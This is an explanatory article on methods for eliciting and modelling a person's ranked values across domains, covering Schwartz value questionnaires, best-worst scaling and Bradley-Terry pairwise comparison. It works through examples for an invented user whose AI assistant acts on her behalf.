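# Methods for eliciting and learning a person's ranked values across many domains

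## What it means to capture a person's ranked values

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them, and preference learning means inferring it from data, such as their past choices. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists do both, usually for one kind of decision at a time, such as which car to buy, which treatment to accept or which film to watch. It is harder to learn what one person values, and in what order, across many parts of life, well enough that another person or an AI system could choose as that person would. The result is a preference profile, a record of those ranked values in words or numbers.

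Capturing a person's ranked values is hard because nobody can rank every combination of job, apartment, treatment, investment and charity that may come up over ten years, even though anyone can rank five apartments in a few minutes. A profile therefore has to predict thousands of choices from far fewer answers.

Financial advisers need such profiles, and so do relatives who make medical decisions for a patient who cannot speak. In 2026 the need spread to personal agents, AI systems that act for their users as well as answering them. Meta's Muse books travel, fills out forms and negotiates (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). OpenAI's rival product, Dots, sends emails and makes purchases (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). The pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed going further, with language models that emulate a single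 user's personality, values and preferences, so that the user decides only what is worth doing (*Guardian Angels*, 2025).

Ruth, an invented hospital pharmacist, is a user of this kind. She rents an apartment, has a knee that may need surgery, keeps some savings and gives to charity every December. Her assistant has to act for her in work, housing, health, money and charitable giving. Some of this is already available. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes an assistant that watches for apartments matching the user's "budget and preferences". Ruth can type in her budget as a number, but her preferences are harder to capture.

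### Options, attributes, values and domains

An option is anything a person could choose or be given: a job offer, a policy, an AI's answer. Options differ in attributes, such as salary or commuting time. A value is a broader aim, such as security or honesty, that a person holds across situations and that has a priority relative to their other values. A domain is an area of life in which choices arise.

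McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and, following the psychologists Schwartz and Bilsky, describe values as guiding factors in decisions. This makes values useful for predicting a person's choices across many domains. If Ruth puts security first, her assistant can guess from one question, rather than three, that she will want a permanent contract at work, a long lease at home and a cautious fund for her savings. But as McKinlay and colleagues point out, developers must interpret abstract values in each context, and they may disagree. In health, for example, security could mean having an operation now or avoiding surgery for as long as possible.

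A person's preference on even a single attribute can reverse from one situation to another. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that adapt their reasoning to the user, gives the example of someone who prefers a lot of technical jargon while studying for an exam, because the precise terms help her learn. At other times she may want plain words, and a profile that records only "likes jargon" would then be wrong.

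### What an ordering requires

A preference ordering is a person's ranking of options or values from most to least preferred, possibly with ties or gaps. For any two options A and B, Ruth may prefer A, prefer B, or be indifferent, meaning she finds them equally good. Most of the mathematics of preference assumes that her ordering has two properties.

Completeness means that one of those three answers holds for every pair. Transitivity means that if a person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. If Ruth prefers an apartment with a garden to a newly built one, and the newly built one to one beside the station, we can infer by transitivity that she prefers the garden apartment to the one beside the station. This saves only one question with three apartments, but a thousand options form 499,500 pairs, which is too many to ask about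 without some such shortcut.

People do break transitivity, for example when a different attribute stands out in each pair. If the garden decides the first comparison, the new kitchen the second, and the short walk to the train the third, Ruth can end up preferring the station apartment to the garden one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the classic argument that such a cycle is irrational. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the process. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, however much she has already paid, and a real collector would probably notice what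 was happening. For an assistant, the more immediate problem is that a cycle does not single out any of the three apartments.

Completeness is the less realistic of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person choosing among five objects who knows she likes A best has no need to rank the other four. Ruth, likewise, has not ranked most of the options she could. She has never compared a hip clinic with a hedge fund, and such a gap may mean that she has not thought about it yet or that she cannot compare the two at all.

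### When a ranking is enough and when it is not

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* set out the theorem that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. The numbers need not mean anything beyond the order. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent Ruth's ranking of the garden, new and station apartments, and scores of 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. Ordinal information covers only the order of the options, while cardinal information also covers how much one is preferred to another.

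If Ruth can have any of the three apartments, her assistant needs only ordinal information to choose the garden apartment.

Suppose the landlord of the new apartment wants an answer today. If Ruth turns it down, she has a 60% chance of getting the garden apartment and a 40% chance of ending up by the station. Her ranking of the three apartments isn't enough to decide whether to take the new one. A standard way to get the missing information is to ask about lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. The assistant sets the utility of the garden apartment at 1 and the station apartment at 0. It then asks Ruth what chance of getting the garden apartment, and otherwise the station apartment, would be exactly as good to her as having the new apartment for certain. If she says 80%, the new apartment has a utility of 0.8,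 because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Waiting has a utility of only 0.6, so the assistant should sign. If she says 30%, her ranking is the same, but the new apartment has a utility of 0.3 and the assistant should wait.

Trading one attribute against another also requires knowing how strong each preference is. Ruth has two job offers: a hospital that pays $90,000 with a 50-minute commute each way, and a clinic that pays $82,000 with a 15-minute one. If her assistant has recorded only that she prefers more money and a shorter commute, it cannot choose between them. It also needs a weight, a number for how much a given change in one attribute matters relative to changes in the others. If each minute off the one-way commute is worth $300 of salary to Ruth, the 35 minutes she would save are worth $10,500, which is more than the $8,000 difference in pay, so she should take the clinic job. At $200 a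 minute they are worth $7,000, so she should take the hospital job. The two offers are equally good at about $229 a minute. *PrefDisco* makes the same distinction in its user profiles, which record both the direction the user prefers for each attribute and how much that attribute matters. Splitting $1,000 among three charities also depends on strength of preference, since knowing which charity Ruth likes best does not determine how much the other two should get.

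The impossibility results for elections also apply if we try to avoid weights by ranking the options separately on each attribute and then merging the rankings like voters' ballots. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no merging rule can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also yield a complete and transitive overall ordering (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

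Cardinal scores from different domains cannot be compared directly, because each scale, like degrees Celsius, has an arbitrary zero and unit. A score of 0.8 for an apartment places it between Ruth's best and worst apartments, and a score of 0.8 for a knee treatment places it between her best and worst treatments. The equal scores do not mean that she values the two equally. If the assistant measures five domains separately, it cannot tell whether $3,000 should go on surgery or on a rental deposit until Ruth has answered at least one question comparing them.

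### Choices that vary: the Bradley-Terry model

So far Ruth has given the same answer every time. Real people do not, particularly when two options are close. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score u and makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

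P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

When A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that Ruth will choose A 50% of the time. If A's score is 1.1 higher, she chooses it about 75% of the time, and if it is 2.2 higher, about 90%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. The gaps also add up: if Ruth chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the model predicts that she will choose A over C about 90% of the time, even if she has never compared them. This is a looser form of transitivity that allows for occasional odd answers, and it lets analysts fit scores to a modest number of comparisons.

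The model also handles an old puzzle about indifference. It involves 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. Transitivity would then make her indifferent between the first cup and the last, which is absurd. In the model, if each grain lowers a cup's score by 0.005, she picks the less sweet of two neighbours 50.1% of the time, which is nearly a coin toss, but picks the first cup over the last 99.3% of the time.

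The gap between two options' Bradley-Terry scores measures how reliably someone picks one over the other, which doesn't always match how much she cares about the difference. Ruth would almost always take $101 over $100, so the model would give them very different scores, even though only a dollar is at stake. Analysts who read the scores as strengths of desire assume that reliability and importance go together. That assumption is reasonable for options that differ in many ways at once, but poor for pairs like this one.

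### What people say and what they do

Evidence about preferences comes in two forms: stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices imply. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists largely did not adopt this definition, but they came to distrust surveys.

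*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths and weaknesses of each method. With stated preferences, a researcher can ask about any situation, including ones that have never occurred, and can vary one attribute while holding the rest fixed. The drawback is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they will do and what they then do. Revealed preferences don't have that bias, but the choices they are inferred from can have other causes. If Ruth lives by the station, she may like trains, or she may have been unable to afford anywhere else. In a large American survey of older people, answers to hypothetical questions implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, but estimates from what people later did were smaller.

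The pattern of a person's answers may be informative even when the levels are wrong. Méango and colleagues note that a respondent who reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays plainly differs from one who reports 90% when the wage is high and 10% otherwise, even if both exaggerate.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence when an AI agent acts on someone's behalf, which is the setting that matters for Ruth. In the study, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of money lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones. An agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%, and two past choices were enough to match it. The problem seems to be how people write instructions, because instructions that an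 AI composed for the same task did about as well as the choice data. Three points is a small difference, and lotteries are a narrow domain in which past and future choices look alike. For a decision such as whether to have a knee operation, people have no such record of similar recent choices. Choices worked better for about half the participants and instructions for about a quarter, with the rest tied. When people had to pick which agent would act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one, so asking Ruth which method suits her is not much help.

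How abstractly a question names an attribute also matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who had first said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them in an AI's answers, and had then rated answers from 21 language models. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measurable text features meant to stand for that quality. Concrete requests matched the ratings more closely, as people who asked for shorter answers gave length less credit. An assistant can act on Ruth's request to "keep it under a page", but if she says "I want it factual", it has to guess what she would count as factual.

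Sometimes what a person says they want differs from what they choose because the person is conflicted. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared the two in young adults. Participants spent one minute with a mock social media feed of eight posts while researchers counted what they engaged with. They also divided 10 coins among types of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. The researchers were looking for people who engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. An assistant that learned from such a person's clicks would predict the next click well, but it would fill the feed with material the person had said they wanted little or none of. Choosing "as that person would" can mean choosing as they do in the moment or as they would on reflection, and whoever builds the profile has to decide which before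 collecting any data.

### The families of method

In either case, Ruth's preferences can't be observed directly, so every method infers them from indirect evidence. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) treats the user's profile as a hidden state and each answer as a partial observation of it. Some of the evidence can come from sources other than the user. The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first learns how preferences are related from a large population of simulated users, then adjusts to the one person it serves. The main families of methods differ in their inputs and outputs.

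| Family of method | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | The person's ratings or rankings of broad values | A priority order of values |
| Pairwise comparison | Choices between two options at a time | A score for each option, and so an ordering |
| Trade-off tasks | Choices among options that differ on several attributes | Weights for the attributes |
| Adaptive questioning | Answers to questions that a program picks one by one | Probabilities for the person's possible preferences |
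| Observed behaviour | Records of purchases, bookings and other actions | A utility function that would explain the actions |
| Other people's answers | A few answers from the person and many from others | Predicted answers to questions the person never saw |
| Interviews with language models | A conversation | A written profile, or a language model that answers in the person's place |

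## Measuring values with questionnaires

Researchers who use a fixed questionnaire ask everyone the same questions and score the answers by the same rules. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used theory behind such questionnaires. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon had already listed six types of values in 1931, and Milton Rokeach had listed 36 values in 1973. Schwartz mainly added an account of how values relate to one another.

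### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, are compatible, so one action can serve both. A surfing trip, for example, brings pleasure and excitement. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, conflict, so one action can rarely serve both. The circle is continuous, and researchers can divide it into as many values as they need. Schwartz used ten in 1992, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) used 19.

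Measuring narrower values can separate motives that a broad score combines. The ten-value version, for example, has a single score for security. But in a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the stability of society tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, while how much people valued their own safety did not predict that view.

The 19 values fall into four broad groups. Openness to change (independence and excitement) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (care for other people and for nature).

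The circle also makes it possible to estimate how a person ranks some values from their answers about others. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz explains that when a behaviour or attitude is linked to one value, its links with the other values usually weaken steadily in both directions around the circle. Religious people, for example, tend to rank tradition high and hedonism low. If Ruth's assistant knows only that she ranks security high, it can guess that she ranks stimulation low.

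### Scoring one person

Researchers measure the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 one-sentence descriptions of a person, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one for valuing nature, "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "values" never appears, because many people have never put their values into words. Four of the six points are on the "like me" side, because most people find most values desirable and need more points there to tell them apart. Nine out of ten people finish in four to eight minutes.

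Suppose Ruth fills it in. Her assistant scores her answers in three steps:

1. Average the three ratings for each value. Ruth rates the three descriptions of personal security 6, 6 and 5, which gives 5.67.
2. Average all 57 ratings. Ruth's overall average is 4.00.
3. Subtract the overall average from each value's average. Ruth's score for personal security is 5.67 − 4.00 = +1.67.

Psychologists call the third step centring, or ipsatising. The table gives Ruth's results alongside a typical score, which is the median across the 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) studied in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*.

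| Value | What it covers | Ruth's average rating | Ruth's centred score | Typical centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security–personal | Safety in one's own surroundings | 5.67 | +1.67 | +0.28 |
| Benevolence–caring | The welfare of people close to one | 5.33 | +1.33 | +0.79 |
| Benevolence–dependability | Being reliable and trustworthy to them | 5.00 | +1.00 | +0.73 |
| Universalism–concern | Equality, justice and protection for all | 5.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
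| Self-direction–action | Freedom to decide what to do | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.60 |
| Security–societal | Safety and stability of society | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.32 |
| Self-direction–thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.58 |
| Universalism–tolerance | Acceptance of people unlike oneself | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.37 |
| Conformity–rules | Keeping to rules and laws | 4.33 | +0.33 | −0.26 |
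| Universalism–nature | Protecting the natural environment | 4.00 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting other people | 4.00 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.67 | −0.33 | +0.23 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 3.67 | −0.33 | +0.08 |
| Face | Protecting one's public image | 3.67 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| Humility | Accepting that one is a small part of things | 3.67 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
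| Tradition | Keeping up customs or religion | 3.00 | −1.00 | −0.72 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 2.67 | −1.33 | −0.11 |
| Power–resources | Control through wealth | 2.33 | −1.67 | −1.33 |
| Power–dominance | Control over people | 2.00 | −2.00 | −1.40 |

Ruth's second-highest value, caring for people close to her, also has the highest median score, so it does little to distinguish her from other people. Her scores for personal security and stimulation are much further from the medians. This comparison is only a rough guide. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against using the medians as norms, because people in different groups may use the rating scale differently and most of the samples were not representative.

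Centring doesn't change Ruth's own ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score. It matters when the assistant compares her with other people or feeds her scores into a model trained on them. Suppose a colleague also averages 5.67 on personal security, but his overall average is 5.50. His centred score is only +0.17, because he rates security as highly as Ruth does but, unlike her, doesn't put it well ahead of his other values.

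The usual argument for centring is that most decisions involve several values at once. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* gives the example of a boss who makes an unreasonable request. Conformity and security are reasons to comply, and self-direction is a reason to refuse, so the person's response depends on which they put first. Centring can also change research results. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which people who valued power tended to be less agreeable. The correlation was −0.57 with centred scores and −0.25 with raw scores.

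Borg and Bardi nevertheless argue against discarding the overall average, because someone who rates every value highly may be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low, and centring makes the two look alike. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values*, report that people with higher averages are more optimistic and have a clearer sense of direction in life. An assistant can store the average alongside the centred scores.

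### How far to trust the scores

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 if people's answers to the items for one value are unrelated and near 1 if they are closely related. Because each value had only three items, they set a lenient threshold of 0.60. Fifteen of the 19 values passed it in at least 41 of the 49 groups, and the average alpha was 0.70. The other four passed it less often: freedom of thought in 35 groups (average alpha 0.65), achievement in 27 (0.60), personal security in 16 (0.58) and humility in 4 (0.47). In the pooled data, the 19 values were in the predicted order around the circle.

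Ruth's top value is therefore one of the least reliably measured. If people's ratings of personal security have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of one person's score is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Ruth's personal security score is only 0.33 ahead of her score for caring for people close to her, so her assistant should not treat the order of those two as settled. Personal security is 3 points ahead of stimulation, a gap far too large to come from measurement error of this size.

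Merging values makes the scores more reliable. The average alpha was 0.76 for the ten original values and 0.84 for the four broad groups. But merging values also hides differences between them. Ruth's four openness values (counting hedonism) average −0.17, which looks like indifference, although she likes making her own decisions and dislikes excitement.

### Rating, ranking and best-worst choice

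The PVQ-RR uses ratings, which are quick and easy to give even for long lists, but people tend to rate nearly everything as important. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere gave 202 Australians the older Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate abstract terms such as "creativity" from −1 to 7. Four of the ten values had the same average rating, 4.36.

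Full ranking, which most early research on values used, prevents respondents from calling everything important. It is harder work than rating, and gets harder as the list grows. It also forces distinctions that respondents may not feel. Ruth gave the same average rating to rules, tolerance and freedom of thought. In a ranking she would have to put one of them first, and her assistant could not tell that forced choice from a real preference. Ranks also don't show how much more one value matters than the next. Lee and colleagues note that in many earlier studies, ratings and rankings put a group's values in a similar order overall, but the correlations between values differed between the two methods. Similar group averages therefore give little assurance that both methods would produce the same profile for one person.

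Best-worst choice is a compromise between the two. The respondent sees a few values at a time and picks the most and the least important. The refined version for Schwartz's theory has 21 sets of five, arranged so that each value appears five times and each pair of values appears together once. Each set contains ten pairs, and the two picks give the order of seven of them, because the most important value ranks above the other four and the least important ranks below the remaining three.

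A value's simplest score is the number of times a person picked it as best minus the number of times she picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. If Ruth picks personal security as best four times out of five and never as worst, it scores +0.8. If she picks stimulation as worst three times out of five and never as best, it scores −0.6. Every set adds one "best" and one "worst", so each person's scores add up to zero. Scores can only be compared within one person, because someone who cares deeply about all the values could have the same scores as someone who hardly cares about any.

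Lee and colleagues gave an early best-worst task to another 404 people. Questionnaires containing this task took 12 minutes less on average than those containing the older survey, and the order of the values around the circle was closer to the predicted one (a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.73). The researchers also correlated the ten values with 20 everyday behaviours, two chosen to express each value. Raw ratings gave 86 significant correlations between values and behaviours meant to express other values, while best-worst scores gave 28. Adjusting the ratings for each person's average reduced the 86 to 20, so ordinary ratings can provide much of the advantage of best-worst choice once they are adjusted. The task may not save time compared with the PVQ-RR, which is much quicker than the older survey.

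*Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* introduced the refined version in three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants. The results supported the 19 values and a new one, animal welfare. The third study compared the scale with the PVQ-RR and with behaviour, and found that answers were reliable when people took it again. These results make it unlikely that the circle is just a product of how people use rating scales.

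### Careless answers and longer lists

People who are bored or tired may stop reading the questions. On the PVQ-RR, one sign of this is giving the same rating to all 57 items, which makes every centred score zero. Another is giving very different ratings, such as 6, 1 and 4, to the three items that measure the same value, although honest answers can also vary this much if the items are poorly matched.

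Best-worst choice allows a more direct check. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, counted how often each person picked the same value as most important. They found that 92% of respondents picked at least one value in at least four of the five times it appeared. Someone clicking at random would do this about 13% of the time.

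Researchers can also shorten the task. Lake and colleagues split their surveys into modules of five to ten minutes, spread over several weeks. *When cultures clash* used two items per value instead of three. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey takes two to five minutes, but its average alpha for the ten values is only 0.57. That reliability may be enough to compare countries, where errors average out over thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for acting on one person's behalf.

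None of these formats would work well with a thousand values. Three items per value would take between three and a half and seven hours at the speed of the PVQ-RR. A best-worst design in which every pair of values appeared together once would need 49,950 sets of five. If each value only had to appear five times, 1,000 sets would be enough, and a program that chose each question based on earlier answers could reduce the number further.

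Schwartz's theory avoids this problem by covering all of life with a few broad values. But the questions mention no particular situation, and a person's priorities at work may differ from her priorities at home. Schwartz notes that researchers can reword the instructions for a specific context. If they did this for each of Ruth's five domains, she would answer 285 items in 20 to 40 minutes. That is feasible, but nobody could do it for hundreds of situations, so her assistant would have to predict most of her choices from the general scores.

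### From value scores to actual choices

Value scores predict behaviour better for some values than for others. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2003 study in which Anat Bardi and Schwartz asked people how often they did things chosen to express each of the ten values. Each set of behaviours correlated most strongly with its own value, but the correlations were stronger for stimulation, tradition and hedonism than for benevolence, security, achievement and conformity. This may be because most people lock their doors and keep their promises whatever their priorities are. Ruth's top two values may therefore predict her behaviour less well than her dislike of excitement does.

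Values near the top of a person's list also seem to predict behaviour better, and change less, than those near the bottom. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work on tradition, in which the correlation between the value and traditional behaviour a year later was 0.63 around the 90th percentile of importance and 0.22 around the 10th. In their own study of 2,875 Australian adults, values that were more important to a person tended to be more stable over two years.

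These studies mostly concern how often people do something over months or a year. A single choice is harder to predict, because a value affects behaviour only when something in the situation activates it. Skimina and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's general priorities from the values that matter to her at a given moment. They asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had just been doing and how important nine values had been to them while they did it. The same action can also serve opposing values. Ruth might take an extra shift to help a colleague, while someone else might take it to impress the manager. Across a group, such links can cancel out, so the behaviour seems unrelated to values even though each person acted on one.

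*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether value scores can predict specific choices. Forty people rated the importance of curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness from 0 to 1, then ranked the possible actions in each of 11 household situations. To predict those rankings, the researchers trained a model on about 12,000 situations written by GPT-4. The model estimated how much each action served or harmed each value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

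They then stretched each person's six ratings, turning 0.7 into 0.88 and 0.3 into 0.12, because they assumed that people with strong preferences still tend to give moderate answers. To combine the stretched ratings with these estimates, their program compared the actions two at a time on each value, gave more weight to the values the person had rated as important, and ranked the actions by their average advantage over the others.

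With the person's six ratings, the program's top action matched their first choice 46% of the time, compared with 32% without the ratings. GPT-5, given the same ratings and two other people's answers as examples, matched the first choice 38% of the time. For the whole ranking, the program's average overlap was 73% with the ratings and 61% without them. Both figures should be compared with 55%, the overlap expected between two random orderings of ten actions.

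Participants were told to let their stated values guide their rankings, which probably made the link between the two stronger than it is in everyday life. Even so, the program got more than half of the first choices wrong. An assistant with this accuracy could use value scores to suggest a few options to Ruth, but it should not pick one for her without asking.

### What the scores leave out

Even perfectly reliable value scores would not show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Ruth's scores, for example, cannot show whether she would prefer the hospital job at $90,000 with a long commute or the clinic job at $82,000 with a short one. None of the 19 values is about commuting, and her low score for power through wealth does not show how much the extra money matters to her, since she may want it for rent or a knee operation.

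Now suppose the clinic job is permanent and the hospital job lasts one year. Ruth's high score for personal security is a reason to take the clinic job. But her centred score of +1.67 is a difference between ratings of how much she resembles people in short descriptions, so her assistant cannot convert it into dollars. The clinic job pays $8,000 less, and the score would be just as strong a reason to take it if it paid $40,000 less.

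## Ranking by pairwise comparison

Ruth's questionnaire did not show whether she puts her own security ahead of caring for the people close to her. Giving her choices in which she can have only one of the two is a more direct test. Suppose her mother has had a fall in another city, and Ruth can move in with her for three months only by giving up a permanent contract. One answer is weak evidence, because Ruth might choose differently next week, or if her cousin had fallen instead. In pairwise comparison, she answers many questions of the form "A or B?", and a program places the values on a scale based on how often she chooses each one over the others.

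### Judgements that vary around a true score

The theory behind pairwise comparison comes from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He proposed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. An item's true score is the strength of its most common impression. The further apart two items' true scores are, the more often the higher one wins, so we can estimate the distance from the proportion of wins.

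The simplest version assumes that impressions of each item vary independently along bell curves of equal width. The distance between two items is then 1.414 × z, where z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the observed proportion falls. If Ruth picks security over caring 60% of the time, z is 0.25 and the distance is 0.36. At 90%, z is 1.28 and the distance is 1.81. Thurstone warned that extreme proportions are less reliable than middling ones. With ten answers, for example, ten wins instead of nine would raise the distance from 1.81 to infinity. His fuller versions let impressions of some items vary more than others, and let a generous mood raise both impressions at once, but they need at least five items to provide enough pairs to solve for all the unknowns.

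Thurstone meant the law primarily for one person who judges each pair many times, as Ruth does. He extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, but this requires a further assumption about how people differ. The law also suits values because it needs no right answers. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he calls the proportions "merely proportions of similar judgments".

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the bell curve with the logistic curve, which gives similar results and is easier to calculate. Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929 to rate chess players, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

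### Fitting scores to sixty answers

Suppose Ruth's assistant compares four of her values: personal security, caring for people close to her, freedom to make her own decisions, and excitement. The assistant writes ten different dilemmas for each of the six pairs, because Ruth would remember her answer if it repeated one. It puts each value first in half of the pair's dilemmas, in case she favours whichever she reads first. Each row of the table shows how often she chose one value over the others.

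| | Over security | Over caring | Over freedom | Over excitement | Wins out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | – | 6 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| Caring | 4 | – | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Freedom | 3 | 4 | – | 8 | 15 |
| Excitement | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 5 |

The assistant then looks for the maximum-likelihood scores, the ones that make these 60 answers as probable as possible. At those scores, the number of wins the model expects for each value equals the number it actually had. No formula gives the scores directly, but Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, describes a short procedure for finding them. It works with strengths, written s, where the strength of a value is e raised to the power of its score. Every strength starts at 1, and the program updates each one in turn:

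new s_A = [sum over B of (A's wins over B) × s_B / (s_A + s_B)] ÷ [sum over B of (A's losses to B) / (s_A + s_B)]

For security, every fraction is 1/2, so its new strength is 22 ÷ 8 = 2.75. The program updates caring next, using security's new strength. The top line is 4 × 2.75/3.75 + 6 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/2 = 9.93, the bottom line is 6/3.75 + 4/2 + 2/2 = 4.60, and the new strength is 2.16. The program then updates freedom and excitement before starting again with security. After each round, it can rescale the strengths so that they multiply to 1. After two rounds, all four strengths are within about 3% of their final values. In Newman's tests with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, this procedure took 12 rounds on average, while Zermelo's older one took more than 1,200.

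The scores are the natural logarithms of the final strengths.

| Value | Score | Standard error | Chance of beating an average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.84 | 0.33 | 70% |
| Caring | +0.37 | 0.30 | 59% |
| Freedom | +0.02 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Excitement | −1.23 | 0.37 | 23% |

To check the fit, the assistant compares the model's predictions with Ruth's answers.

| Pair | Ruth's answers | Model's prediction |
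|---|---|---|
| Security over caring | 60% | 62% |
| Security over freedom | 70% | 69% |
| Security over excitement | 90% | 89% |
| Caring over freedom | 60% | 58% |
| Caring over excitement | 80% | 83% |
| Freedom over excitement | 80% | 78% |

The match is close, although the model has only three free numbers with which to reproduce six proportions.

The program calculates the standard errors from the amount of information in each pair's answers. If one side of a pair wins with probability p, ten answers carry 10 × p × (1 − p) units of information. That is about 2.4 for security against caring and 1.0 for security against excitement, where the answers are more lopsided and so easier to predict. The program puts these figures in a four-by-four matrix. Each diagonal entry is the total for one value across its pairs, and each other entry is minus the figure for that pair. Inverting the matrix,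 with the scores fixed to add up to zero, gives the variance of each score.

Security is 0.48 ahead of caring, but the standard error of that gap is 0.50, so the 95% interval runs from −0.49 to 1.45. The questionnaire left open which of the two ranks higher, and sixty answers are not enough to decide it. If the gap really is 0.48, deciding it would take about 41 answers per pair, or nearly 250 in all. The data do show that excitement comes last, since even freedom is 1.26 ahead of it, with an interval from 0.18 to 2.34. Any of the other three could be first, second or third. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) shows how to calculate such intervals for ranks when most pairs have never been compared.

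Comparisons require many answers per value. These 60 choices covered only four values, while the questionnaire covered 19 with about as many ratings. But the dilemmas can come from the parts of Ruth's life in which the assistant will act. If she cannot decide, the simplest solution is to count the answer as half a win for each side. The assistant can also reuse answers given in other formats. For example, a ranking of five items contains ten pairwise results, but they are not fully independent, so the standard errors will look smaller than they should.

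### Which pairs to ask about

Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 questions. Schwartz's 19 values plus animal welfare, which was added later, make 20 values, or 190 pairs. At ten seconds a question, one pass takes about half an hour, and ten answers per pair would take more than five hours.

Sorting is much quicker because it relies on transitivity. In merge sort, Ruth's assistant splits the 20 values into small groups, orders each group, and then merges the groups two at a time. To merge two ordered lists, it asks her to compare the top value of each, moves the winner to a new list, and repeats. This takes at most 69 questions for 20 values. No method can guarantee fewer than 62, because there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number remaining. The usual rule of thumb, n log2 n, gives 86, which is too high for a list this short.

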